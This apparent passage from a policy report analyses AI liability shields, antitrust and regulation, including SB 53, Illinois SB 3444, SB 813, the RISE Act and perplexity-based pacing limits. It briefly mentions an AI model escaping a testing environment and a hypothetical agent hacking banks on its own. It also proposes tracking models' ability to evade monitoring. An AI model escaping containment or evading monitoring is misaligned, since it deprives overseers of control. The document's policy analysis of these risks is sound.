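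Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said Anthropic agreed with the administration in many areas, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reported that a week later Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, publicly rebutted the charge and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company. Anthropic had already addressed start-ups in its September endorsement of SB 53, praising the bill for exempting smaller companies that "should not bear unnecessary regulatory burdens."

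SB 53's exemption for start-ups is the best answer to Sacks, because a company trying to use the law against them would have wanted it to cover them. The competitors it covers are mostly as large as Anthropic or larger, and writing a framework costs them very little compared with training a model. The law also can't do much to raise prices, because publishing a document doesn't make another subscription more expensive to provide.

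Sacks may have had later rules in mind. A law that starts with disclosure can later require audits or expensive tests, and a legislature can lower a revenue threshold to cover smaller companies. In June 2026 Anthropic went well beyond disclosure and proposed that the federal government test advanced models and be able to block or reverse releases that fail. Such a system could delay Anthropic's own releases, which counts against the idea that it supports only rules that are easy for it. But a two-month delay could ruin a young company with one product, while Anthropic could keep selling its older models. Exempting start-ups would spare them this burden, but an exemption might not be safe.

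### How exempt companies can still be affected

A start-up exempt from SB 53 can still be sued for negligence, and the plaintiff can cite the leading firms' practices. SB 53 makes those practices easier to cite by requiring the leading firms to publish them. A practice that starts at Anthropic or OpenAI could therefore affect a company that no legislature meant to cover.

Suppose a safeguard costs any developer $6 million a year, and prevents $50 million in everyday harm at a leading developer but only $500,000 at a start-up with 1% as many users. A jury that weighed costs against benefits, as Hand did with the tugboats' radios, would expect the leader, but not the start-up, to have the safeguard. A jury that considered only what well-known companies do might blame both for lacking it.

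The risk of catastrophic misuse doesn't fall in proportion to the number of users, because a single attacker may be enough. If the start-up's model could help that attacker as much as the leader's could, the start-up has nearly as much reason to pay the $6 million. The rule would then be reasonable even though the leader would gain from its rival's higher costs.

Few start-ups are likely to face such suits, because plaintiffs' lawyers prefer defendants that can pay. Start-ups will probably feel the pressure sooner from insurers and business customers, who may ask for the safeguards that leading firms use because they don't know what else to ask for.

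### Developers that publish their weights

Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. Several of the leading firms' usual safeguards are impossible for these developers, not just expensive. A company that runs its own model can screen requests, ban users, or withdraw the model if it turns out to be dangerous, but a developer cannot do this for copies of an open-weight model on other people's computers. Users can also remove the protections built into the model.

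If courts or legislatures made continuous monitoring the standard for everyone, they would in effect ban the release of powerful open weights. Companies that sell access to closed models would benefit, because a free model limits what they can charge. In the subscription example, losing the free alternative would make buyers less willing to leave, so the price would rise to cover more of the rivals' extra cost.

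Such a standard can still be legitimate. If a model could give thousands of people serious help with a biological weapon, there is a strong reason not to publish it, because nobody could recall it afterwards. Requiring monitoring for a model without dangerous abilities would protect closed developers' sales but hardly anyone's safety. A fair rule would depend on what the model can do once someone has stripped out its safeguards. It would also let the developer comply through measures that still work after publication, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data. Revenue thresholds are a poor substitute because a developer may earn little from a widely used model that it gives away.

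### OpenAI's plan for a national law

OpenAI has also tried to turn the state laws into a general standard. OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal framework based on the laws of California, New York and Illinois, a stronger CAISI (the federal testing center), and wider preparation for AI-related emergencies. Under this approach, which the company calls "reverse federalism," states pass matching laws and Congress then adopts what they have in common.

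According to the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, the federal law would then displace the states' laws. CAISI would have to evaluate advanced models before release, but it couldn't block their release, and a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The institute warns that Congress could displace the state laws quickly, while the tests and auditors meant to replace them might take years to develop.

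OpenAI wants CAISI to develop some of the missing measurements with the companies it measures. Developers know the most about their models, so leaving them out would be foolish. But CAISI counts only about five frontier labs, and a participating lab could steer it toward tests that the lab already runs cheaply or on which its models do well. A competitor that didn't take part would have to rebuild its testing program around another company's methods. CAISI could limit this risk by publishing drafts and taking comments from smaller and open-weight developers.

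Writing for OpenAI, Lehane (2026) defended the plan partly on behalf of start-ups, arguing in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that a patchwork of state laws would divert their resources from safety. The argument depends on those laws covering start-ups, but SB 53's main duties don't, so the savings from a single national law of this kind would go mostly to OpenAI and its large competitors.

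However, the blueprint doesn't only protect OpenAI. The institute notes that the blueprint rejects a blanket safe harbor for severe harms, and two months later OpenAI asked California to make SB 53 stricter. For a leading developer, the blueprint's biggest advantage over Anthropic's plan is that the government couldn't stop a release.

### Subscribers sue over a slowdown

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate in slowing development for safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies in federal court in California, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). They allege that the companies made an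 illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions less valuable, and they want to represent subscribers nationwide.

This is close to the opposite of raising rivals' costs. If the four leaders slow down together, a company outside the agreement has time to catch up, and the alleged victims are customers rather than rivals. The suit more closely resembles the case against the car makers, who were accused of holding back safety technology, although the AI companies are accused of slowing other development in order to be safer.

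The plaintiffs also point to a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. But that statement asked the government to support a global effort. According to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, the plaintiffs object to "collective restraint," not to one company slowing down by itself or to companies lobbying for regulation or an antitrust exemption.

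The executives' replies in September are therefore the most important evidence, though an executive can publicly praise a competitor's idea without promising to act on it. Amodei had asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations," which suggests he thought some of the necessary talks hadn't been cleared. Altman replied that companies needn't wait for an exemption to begin. His reply would help the plaintiffs if he meant starting joint work, but not if he meant each company improving its own safety.

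American antitrust law generally allows companies to lobby for rules that hurt their competitors, but it may prohibit an agreement that restrains only the companies that join it. A developer worried about antitrust liability therefore has a reason to seek a law instead of an agreement. Because the law would also bind developers that never agreed to slow down, a cautious leading developer's lobbying may threaten smaller rivals more than its private agreements would.

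### The argument over yardsticks

Any shared limit on AI progress needs a measure, and the choice of measure affects which companies have to stop first. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist recommended perplexity in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text after pretraining, its first stage of training, and lower is better. Developers usually report its logarithm, called loss. OpenAI's loss fell from about 0.99 with GPT-3.5 to about 0.76 when its models began to solve open problems in mathematics. If those are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.7 equally likely word fragments, and the later models' to a choice among 2.1.

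Pachocki proposed that developers agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross them until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Altman and Greg Brockman followed with an essay on November 30. Neither essay provided for outside checks, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

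Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected to using loss as the basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model practices tasks and gets rewarded for good results. OpenAI's models illustrate the problem:

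| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.88 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model. Kaplan also argued that developers could easily make their loss look worse without weakening the model, and that a limit on pretraining would push them toward more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, illustrate the first problem with a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could still be extremely capable. They still think a limit would help if a reasonable third party enforced it.

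Neither company has published an analysis of who would gain from each measure, so any answer is an inference. A limit on perplexity alone should favor developers that are good at reinforcement learning. Ivanov estimates in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* that open-weight models with the same perplexity still improved about half as fast as the best open-weight models overall. If that held for closed models, a company that was good at reinforcement learning could keep much of its pace under such a limit.

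OpenAI doesn't look like the obvious winner from a limit near its current level. According to *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), its pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 but has improved greatly since GPT-5.3. The limit would restrain pretraining just as it is going well, while competitors caught up. OpenAI would gain if it could keep using a model already past the limit and nobody else could build one.

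Anthropic might even benefit from the limit on pretraining that it criticized. It has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, according to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), and the limit would not restrict that work. Kaplan would rather track finished models' overall abilities, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much they speed up AI research, with outside auditors working inside the labs. Tracking the speedup would most affect developers that get the most research help from their own models, which may well include Anthropic. Auditors would be a larger expense for a small lab than for either company.

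Larsen and Dean would instead limit the share of computing power that a company spends on making models more capable, perhaps to 15%. A company with many customers could use the rest to serve them, but a young lab without a product would have no profitable use for it. This measure therefore probably favors established companies the most, even though it comes from outside the industry.

The details of a measure can matter as much as the choice between measures. OpenAI and Anthropic each calculate loss on their own private code. Suppose two labs have equally capable models, but one lab's code is repetitive and easy to predict. That lab's model might have a loss of 0.70 while the other's has 0.80, and a common limit of 0.70 would stop only the first lab. Open-weight developers couldn't choose a favorable test like this, because anyone can download their models and measure them on any text, as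 Ivanov did. Larsen, Lifland and Westover think a third party could fairly easily build one test set for all the frontier companies, which would prevent closed developers from choosing their own test too.

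## Liability shields for developers that keep their commitments

A leading developer may gain from a law that raises its rivals' costs, but it could gain more from one that protects it from lawsuits. Since 2025, legislators and policy writers have proposed several of these liability shields for AI. They offer developers roughly the trade that Maine offered its doctors. A company becomes harder to sue if it publishes and follows safety rules or passes an outside check. A shield could solve Firm A's problem, because a company that can't lose a lawsuit over its tenth promise has little reason to delete that promise, but it could also protect companies that promise very little.

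### Illinois's SB 3444

Illinois state senator Bill Cunningham introduced SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (Illinois General Assembly, 2026), in February 2026. Under the bill, a developer would not be liable for a "critical harm" if it had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly, had published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model, and had published a transparency report at release. Recklessness usually means knowingly taking a serious and unjustified risk, so victims who could prove only carelessness would recover nothing from a developer that met the other conditions.

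A critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in property damage. It also had to involve a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or a model that did something criminal with no meaningful human involvement. Because of the minimum size, a developer could be better off causing a larger loss. If a developer carelessly released an AI agent that hacked into banks on its own and did $900 million in damage, the banks could sue for negligence. If the damage were $1.1 billion, a developer that met the shield's conditions would owe nothing.

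The protocol had to summarize seven topics, including "whether and how" the developer would use outside evaluators and what it "may" do if a model crossed a danger threshold. A developer could have met the evaluator requirement by writing that it would use none. As under SB 53, the developer chose its own commitments, but it had much more to lose by breaking one. If a developer has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of negligently causing a $5 billion critical harm, the shield is worth $5 million a year. A promise that creates a 10% chance of breaking the protocol and losing the shield then costs the developer $500,000 a year. In the earlier example of audits under SB 53, a promise with the same failure rate cost only $10,000 a year without audits and $80,000 with them.

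The bill required a developer to follow its protocol only until it released the model, so the developer could apparently stop monitoring the model the next day and keep the shield. A developer that had written a protocol could also qualify by accepting the European Union's safety requirements or by agreeing to let a federal agency test its models. The bill didn't explicitly require this developer to follow its protocol, or the agency to find the models safe.

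OpenAI supported the bill, while Anthropic called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability" (Munis, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*, 2026). Anat Lior, a law professor, told Munis that people hurt by highly dangerous activities don't usually have to prove intent or recklessness. Gabriel Weil, who wants liability to be central to AI governance, called the bill "pretty indefensible." Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said that 90% of people his group polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability (Capitol Fax, *It's just a bill*, 2026). As he described it, the question didn't mention any conditions, so the poll is weak evidence of what people think about a shield that companies would have to earn.

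In May, OpenAI told the Illinois Senate that it did not support the liability shield. Its representative, Caitlin Niedermeyer, said the company had backed the bill as a step toward matching national standards and had been "silent" on the shield, according to Transformer's *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*. That account is hard to accept, because the bill's sponsor had called it "an initiative of OpenAI" and the bill would have done almost nothing without the shield. Publishing a protocol was only a condition for protection, so a developer that published nothing would have faced no penalty.

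OpenAI also endorsed SB 315, the Illinois bill that requires audits, and the legislature passed it. SB 3444 stalled. The Illinois General Assembly's *Bill Status for SB 3444* (2026) shows no vote, and its latest entry is an April 24 committee deadline.

### Shields that depend on an outside check

SB 3444 did not assign anyone to check whether developers followed their protocols. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) had proposed a liability shield for developers that pass yearly audits. A government commission would license private organizations to write safety standards and audit participating developers against them. Participation would be voluntary, and developers that passed would be immune from tort suits over other people's misuse of their models, unless they had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

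A developer would remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, including an escape from a testing environment, so the plan wouldn't have protected OpenAI from suits over the Hugging Face incident. Ball also considers limiting the shield to smaller harms, such as those causing less than $500 million in property damage. SB 3444 did nearly the reverse, limiting its shield to very large harms.

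Ball argues that negligence law is a poor way to govern misuse of a technology that people will use for almost everything. Victims of phone fraud can't sue the phone company, and Ball thinks making a developer pay for whatever people do with its AI would be similarly unreasonable. Lawsuits are also expensive. By the estimates he cites, only about half of the money from tort suits reaches victims, compared with 85% under the federal program for people injured by vaccines. Without a shield, judges and juries with no special knowledge of AI could also end up writing the first standards.

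The comparison between AI developers and phone companies is weaker than it looks, because a developer can train its model to refuse to help with a weapon, while a phone company can't design a phone that blocks lies. The figures on legal costs are a good argument for a compensation fund, but Ball's seven-element plan doesn't include one.

Ball has a clever answer to the danger that developers will choose the most lenient auditor. If the government finds an auditor negligent, it can revoke the auditor's license, and every developer the auditor certified loses its liability protection. A careful developer therefore has a reason to avoid an auditor with careless clients. But if two auditors certified all the leading developers, revoking one license could expose half of them to lawsuits at once, so officials might hesitate to do it.

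California considered a similar plan in SB 813. Its sponsor was the policy group Fathom, where Ball was a fellow when he published his proposal. Fathom also hoped to become one of the certifiers, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Legislators weakened the protection until very little remained.

| Version of SB 813 | What certification or an audit would do in a lawsuit |
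|---|---|
| March 2025 | Defeat any claim for injury or property damage, except one for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | Create a presumption that the developer took due care, which contrary evidence could overcome |
| January 2026 | Nothing specified |
| September 2026, as signed | Count as relevant but not conclusive |

The California Senate Judiciary Committee gave a hypothetical example of the problem with the first version. A company buys a certified self-driving system, notices serious safety problems and puts its cars on the road anyway. If a car kills a pedestrian, the family can sue neither the company nor the developer. The committee also feared that certifiers would compete for clients by lowering their standards. A group of trial lawyers argued that the shield was unnecessary, because a company that meets a good standard can already tell the jury that it did.

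Governor Newsom signed the final version of SB 813 on September 9, 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency has until 2028 to set criteria for approving independent verifiers, and no developer has to hire one. The trade group TechNet had complained in January that the plan lacked "clear incentives" (California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026)). Without a liability shield, a developer would pay for an audit mainly to win the trust of customers and insurers, and it might decide against one because a plaintiff could presumably use a bad audit against it.

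### Protection in exchange for candor

The federal *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), or RISE Act, would protect developers when a licensed professional uses their product to serve a client. If a doctor relies on an AI tool that misreads a scan, the patient could sue the doctor but not the developer. To qualify, the developer would have to publish a technical summary of the product and the instructions that shape its behavior, and tell professionals about its known failures. The bill would not protect developers from liability for recklessness or willful misconduct. Senator Cynthia Lummis, who introduced it, denied that it creates blanket immunity and argued that professionals should stand behind their own advice (Office of Senator Cynthia Lummis, *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility*,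 2025).

She said the bill "doesn't create blanket immunity for AI." That is accurate, because it would still let a stranger hurt in a cyberattack sue.

The RISE Act rewards candor better than the other proposals. A developer can qualify for immunity if it discloses that its tool misses 8% of small tumors, but not if it knows this and hides it. If the developer discovers a serious new failure, it has 30 days to publish it. After that, it loses immunity for any harm caused by not publishing. But a developer that doesn't look for failures has nothing new to publish, and the bill doesn't require the tool to perform well.

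The RISE Act had no cosponsors and had not advanced since its introduction in June 2025 (AIP, *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025*, 2025). Congress has since shown more interest in increasing liability. A Senate draft would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers (Wu, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, 2026). Democrats, who won both chambers in November, are preparing further bills on company liability (EconoTimes, *Democrats Prepare AI Bills on Testing, Consumer Safeguards and Liability*, 2026).

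### Ohio's defense for hacked companies

Ohio passed a more demanding shield in 2018. When hackers steal personal information and the victims sue a company for weak security, the company has a defense if it wrote, maintained and followed a cybersecurity program. The program must also reasonably conform to a recognized outside standard, such as the one published by NIST, the federal standards agency, so a company like Firm B can't qualify just by following four weak rules of its own. The law takes a company's size and resources into account, and gives it a year to catch up when the outside standard changes.

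Utah and Connecticut passed related laws in 2021. Connecticut's law protects a company only from punitive damages, which courts award to punish especially bad conduct, so victims can still recover their losses.

Courts seem to have applied Ohio's defense rarely, if ever, and there appears to be no good evidence that it improved companies' security. A similar law would also be harder to apply to AI developers. Ohio relied on standards that security experts had spent years writing and revising, but nobody has a comparably mature standard for stopping a model from helping with a biological weapon.

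### When looking for problems makes them more expensive

Companies also worry that an internal audit will produce evidence against them. *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability* (1994), by the law professor Jennifer Arlen, explains why this could make enforcement backfire. If a company is liable for its employees' crimes however hard it tried to prevent them, monitoring reduces its liability by deterring some crimes but increases it by helping the government discover the rest. If the increase is larger than the reduction, the company saves money by not monitoring.

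Suppose a developer breaks its framework 10 times a year, and the state discovers 10% of the breaches and fines the developer $1 million for each one it discovers. The expected penalty is $1 million. An internal audit would make staff more careful and cut the breaches to 6, but it would also leave records that raise the chance of discovery to 50%, so the expected penalty would rise to $3 million. Doubling the fine would discourage auditing further, because an audit would then add $4 million to the expected penalty instead of $2 million. But if the state kept the $1 million fine and charged only $100,000 for each breach that the developer found and reported, the developer could audit, report all 6 breaches and pay $600,000. Auditing would then save it $400,000, before the cost of the audit.

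The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) adopted a policy like this in 1995. A company that finds a violation through systematic checks, reports it promptly and fixes it can avoid the punitive part of the fine. The EPA can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the rule, and the policy doesn't cover violations that caused serious harm. Many states went further, letting companies keep audit reports out of court or giving them immunity for violations they disclosed.

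Studies of the EPA's policy are moderately encouraging. Short and Toffel's *Coerced Confessions* (2008) found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if regulators had recently taken enforcement action against them, or if they had immunity for what they disclosed. Their *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011) found that companies that reported violations went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance, though those companies may have been more committed to improving anyway. But Pfaff and Sanchirico's *Big Field, Small Potatoes* (2004) found that the typical self-reported violation was relatively minor and often concerned paperwork rather than pollution.

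Leniency therefore seems to work best alongside a real threat of inspection, which AI developers have rarely faced. Illinois's mandatory audits could supply some of that threat. A White House task force has urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for AI companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. The EPA's policy reduces what a company owes the government but leaves neighbors free to sue over poisoned water, whereas SB 3444 would have taken away the right to sue from victims of an AI disaster.

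### The rule about later repairs

Courts already protect one kind of safety improvement. Under Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a plaintiff can't use a repair made after an injury to prove that the company was negligent beforehand. The usual justification is that companies might otherwise leave a hazard in place. The plaintiff can still use the repair for some other purposes, such as proving that a precaution was feasible if the company denies it.

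The California Supreme Court doubted this justification in *Ault v. International Harvester Co.* (1974). After an accident, the manufacturer had switched to a stronger metal for a vehicle's gearbox. The court thought it unrealistic that a mass producer would keep selling a dangerous product, and risk many more lawsuits, just to avoid making an improvement that could be used as evidence against it. The court let the jury hear about the new metal because the claim was for strict liability rather than negligence.

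The same reasoning suggests that a large developer would keep a filter that prevents frequent injuries even if plaintiffs could cite it. The reasoning applies less well to safeguards against rare catastrophes, which are most of the safeguards that frameworks promise, because removing one probably won't lead to any lawsuit for years.

### Five ways to protect ambitious promises

Legislators could combine parts of these designs in many ways. Five of the main options have quite different effects:

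| Design | Ambition | Vagueness | Compliance | Compensation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude breaches of rules above an outside minimum | Protects higher promises | Little reason to hedge them | No penalty for breaking them | Available if care fell below the minimum |
| Admit breaches only as evidence | Each extra promise carries some risk | Some reason to hedge | Some pressure | Preserved |
| Give a defense for audited compliance | Depends on who writes the standard | Vague rules are easy to pass unless the standard is external | Strong pressure up to the standard | Lost if a compliant firm was careless |
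| Protect revisions announced with reasons | Encourages experiments | Less reason to hedge | Discourages silent breaches | Harder to win without the old rule |
| Let only regulators enforce promises | Depends on penalties | Regulators can demand clarity | Depends on inspections | None for the breach itself |

A law could exclude promises above an outside minimum from liability. If the minimum is six safeguards, Firm A can promise ten, deliver nine and owe nothing. But another firm could promise ten, deliver six and also owe nothing, so readers would learn little from either list. A ban on misleading statements could limit this by penalizing a firm that never intended to deliver. Someone would also have to set the minimum. A June 2026 draft of SB 813 would have had a commission write both a minimum standard and an "advanced safety standard," with no liability solely for missing the advanced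 one (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026)). The final law left out the two-level system.

**Admitting breaches only as evidence.** Many courts already follow this rule. It is the best of the five options for victims, who can use a broken promise to show that a danger was known and a precaution feasible. Firm A's tenth promise still adds to its legal risk, though probably by less if the judge cautions the jury as Florida courts do. This option also needs no new agency, which matters while the outside standards remain unwritten.

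Suppose a developer causes $50 million in expected harm a year and has a 40% chance of having to pay for it, so its expected liability is $20 million. Meeting an outside standard would cost $12 million and cut the harm to $30 million. Without a shield, the developer would pay $12 million for the safeguards plus 40% of $30 million in liability. That total of $24 million is more than its current $20 million, so it won't adopt them. With a complete defense for audited compliance, it would pay only the $12 million and save $8 million. Victims would still bear $30 million in uncompensated harm, because they would suffer $20 million less harm but lose the $20 million they now expect to recover.

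A defense that halved damages would benefit both the developer and victims. The developer would pay $12 million for safeguards and $6 million to victims, still less than $20 million, and victims would bear $24 million instead of $30 million. All of this depends on the outside standard, because if the audit checked only the developer's own framework, the developer could write an easy one, get the full defense and leave the harm at $50 million.

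**Protecting announced revisions.** Firm H, the chatbot company, owed an extra $10 million on average because it once had a strict rule. If courts ignored an old rule whenever the company had published its reasons for changing it, H could try strict rules and drop those that backfired without owing that extra money. But H could also drop a rule that worked, to gain $6 million in business, and publish a plausible excuse. Protection should therefore require records from before the change and cover only models released afterward. Even then, it could deprive families like the Raines of some of their best evidence, so a court might refuse to admit the old rule as proof of carelessness but allow it as evidence of what the company knew.

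**Leaving enforcement to regulators.** A regulator can treat Firm A's missing tenth safeguard more leniently than a broken promise that endangered people, and can reduce the penalty if the firm reported the breach itself. It can also demand a clearer promise before anyone gets hurt. But the fines normally go to the government, and a regulator may bring as few cases as the FTC did over privacy. If the law also barred victims from using broken promises as evidence in private lawsuits, they would lose that evidence even when the regulator did nothing.

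### The case against any shield

A company can usually tell a jury that it followed a respected standard or passed an audit. A complete shield therefore changes the verdict only when the jury would have found the company careless despite this evidence. Sometimes the jury would be wrong, and the shield would correct the mistake. In other cases the standard would be out of date, or the company would have noticed a danger that the auditor missed. Protecting the company in those cases removes its reason to act on what it knows, which is especially risky when models change every few months.

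Some critics would go further and impose strict liability, which would make developers pay for harm whether or not they were careless. Courts already apply it to activities such as blasting. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* proposed it for frontier models that cause at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure. SB 3444 set nearly the same thresholds but would have reduced victims' rights when harm reached them.

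The institute argues that victims can't prove negligence when a few companies hold the evidence. Strict liability would also make the wording of a framework largely irrelevant to fault. Firm A would pay for its $1 million in harm whether it had promised ten safeguards or four, and Firm B would pay $3 million. Firm A would therefore save nothing by deleting a promise, and it would add the tenth safeguard if doing so cost less than the roughly $400,000 it would save. Frameworks could still matter in cases about misleading statements or punitive damages, but a developer would have much less reason to weaken them.

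Ball's objection to making developers pay for users' crimes is stronger under strict liability, because a developer would pay even if it had done everything reasonable to prevent them. The institute's proposal would also hold a developer that publishes a model's weights liable for foreseeable catastrophes for five years, including those caused by modified versions. That could end the release of powerful open models, even some whose benefits outweigh their risks. Even under strict liability, a developer worth $50 billion that could cause $500 billion in damage might ignore up to nine-tenths of the harm when deciding what to spend on prevention, because it couldn't pay more than it is worth.

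The proposal wouldn't cover most smaller cases, such as a single suicide, where plaintiffs could still use a company's old rules to prove negligence. Another Illinois bill, H.B. 5044, would address some of these cases by treating chatbots as products and making providers strictly liable for the harm their chatbots cause (EPIC (2026)).

Strict liability also doesn't solve the problem Arlen identified, since her argument was about companies that are liable no matter how careful they are. Victims would still have to show which model contributed to an attack, and the developer's records might be the only proof. If detailed logs raised the chance of tracing an attack from 30% to 90%, they would triple the developer's expected liability for each attack. Unless the logs also prevented most attacks, the developer would save money by not keeping them, so a regulator would have to require them.
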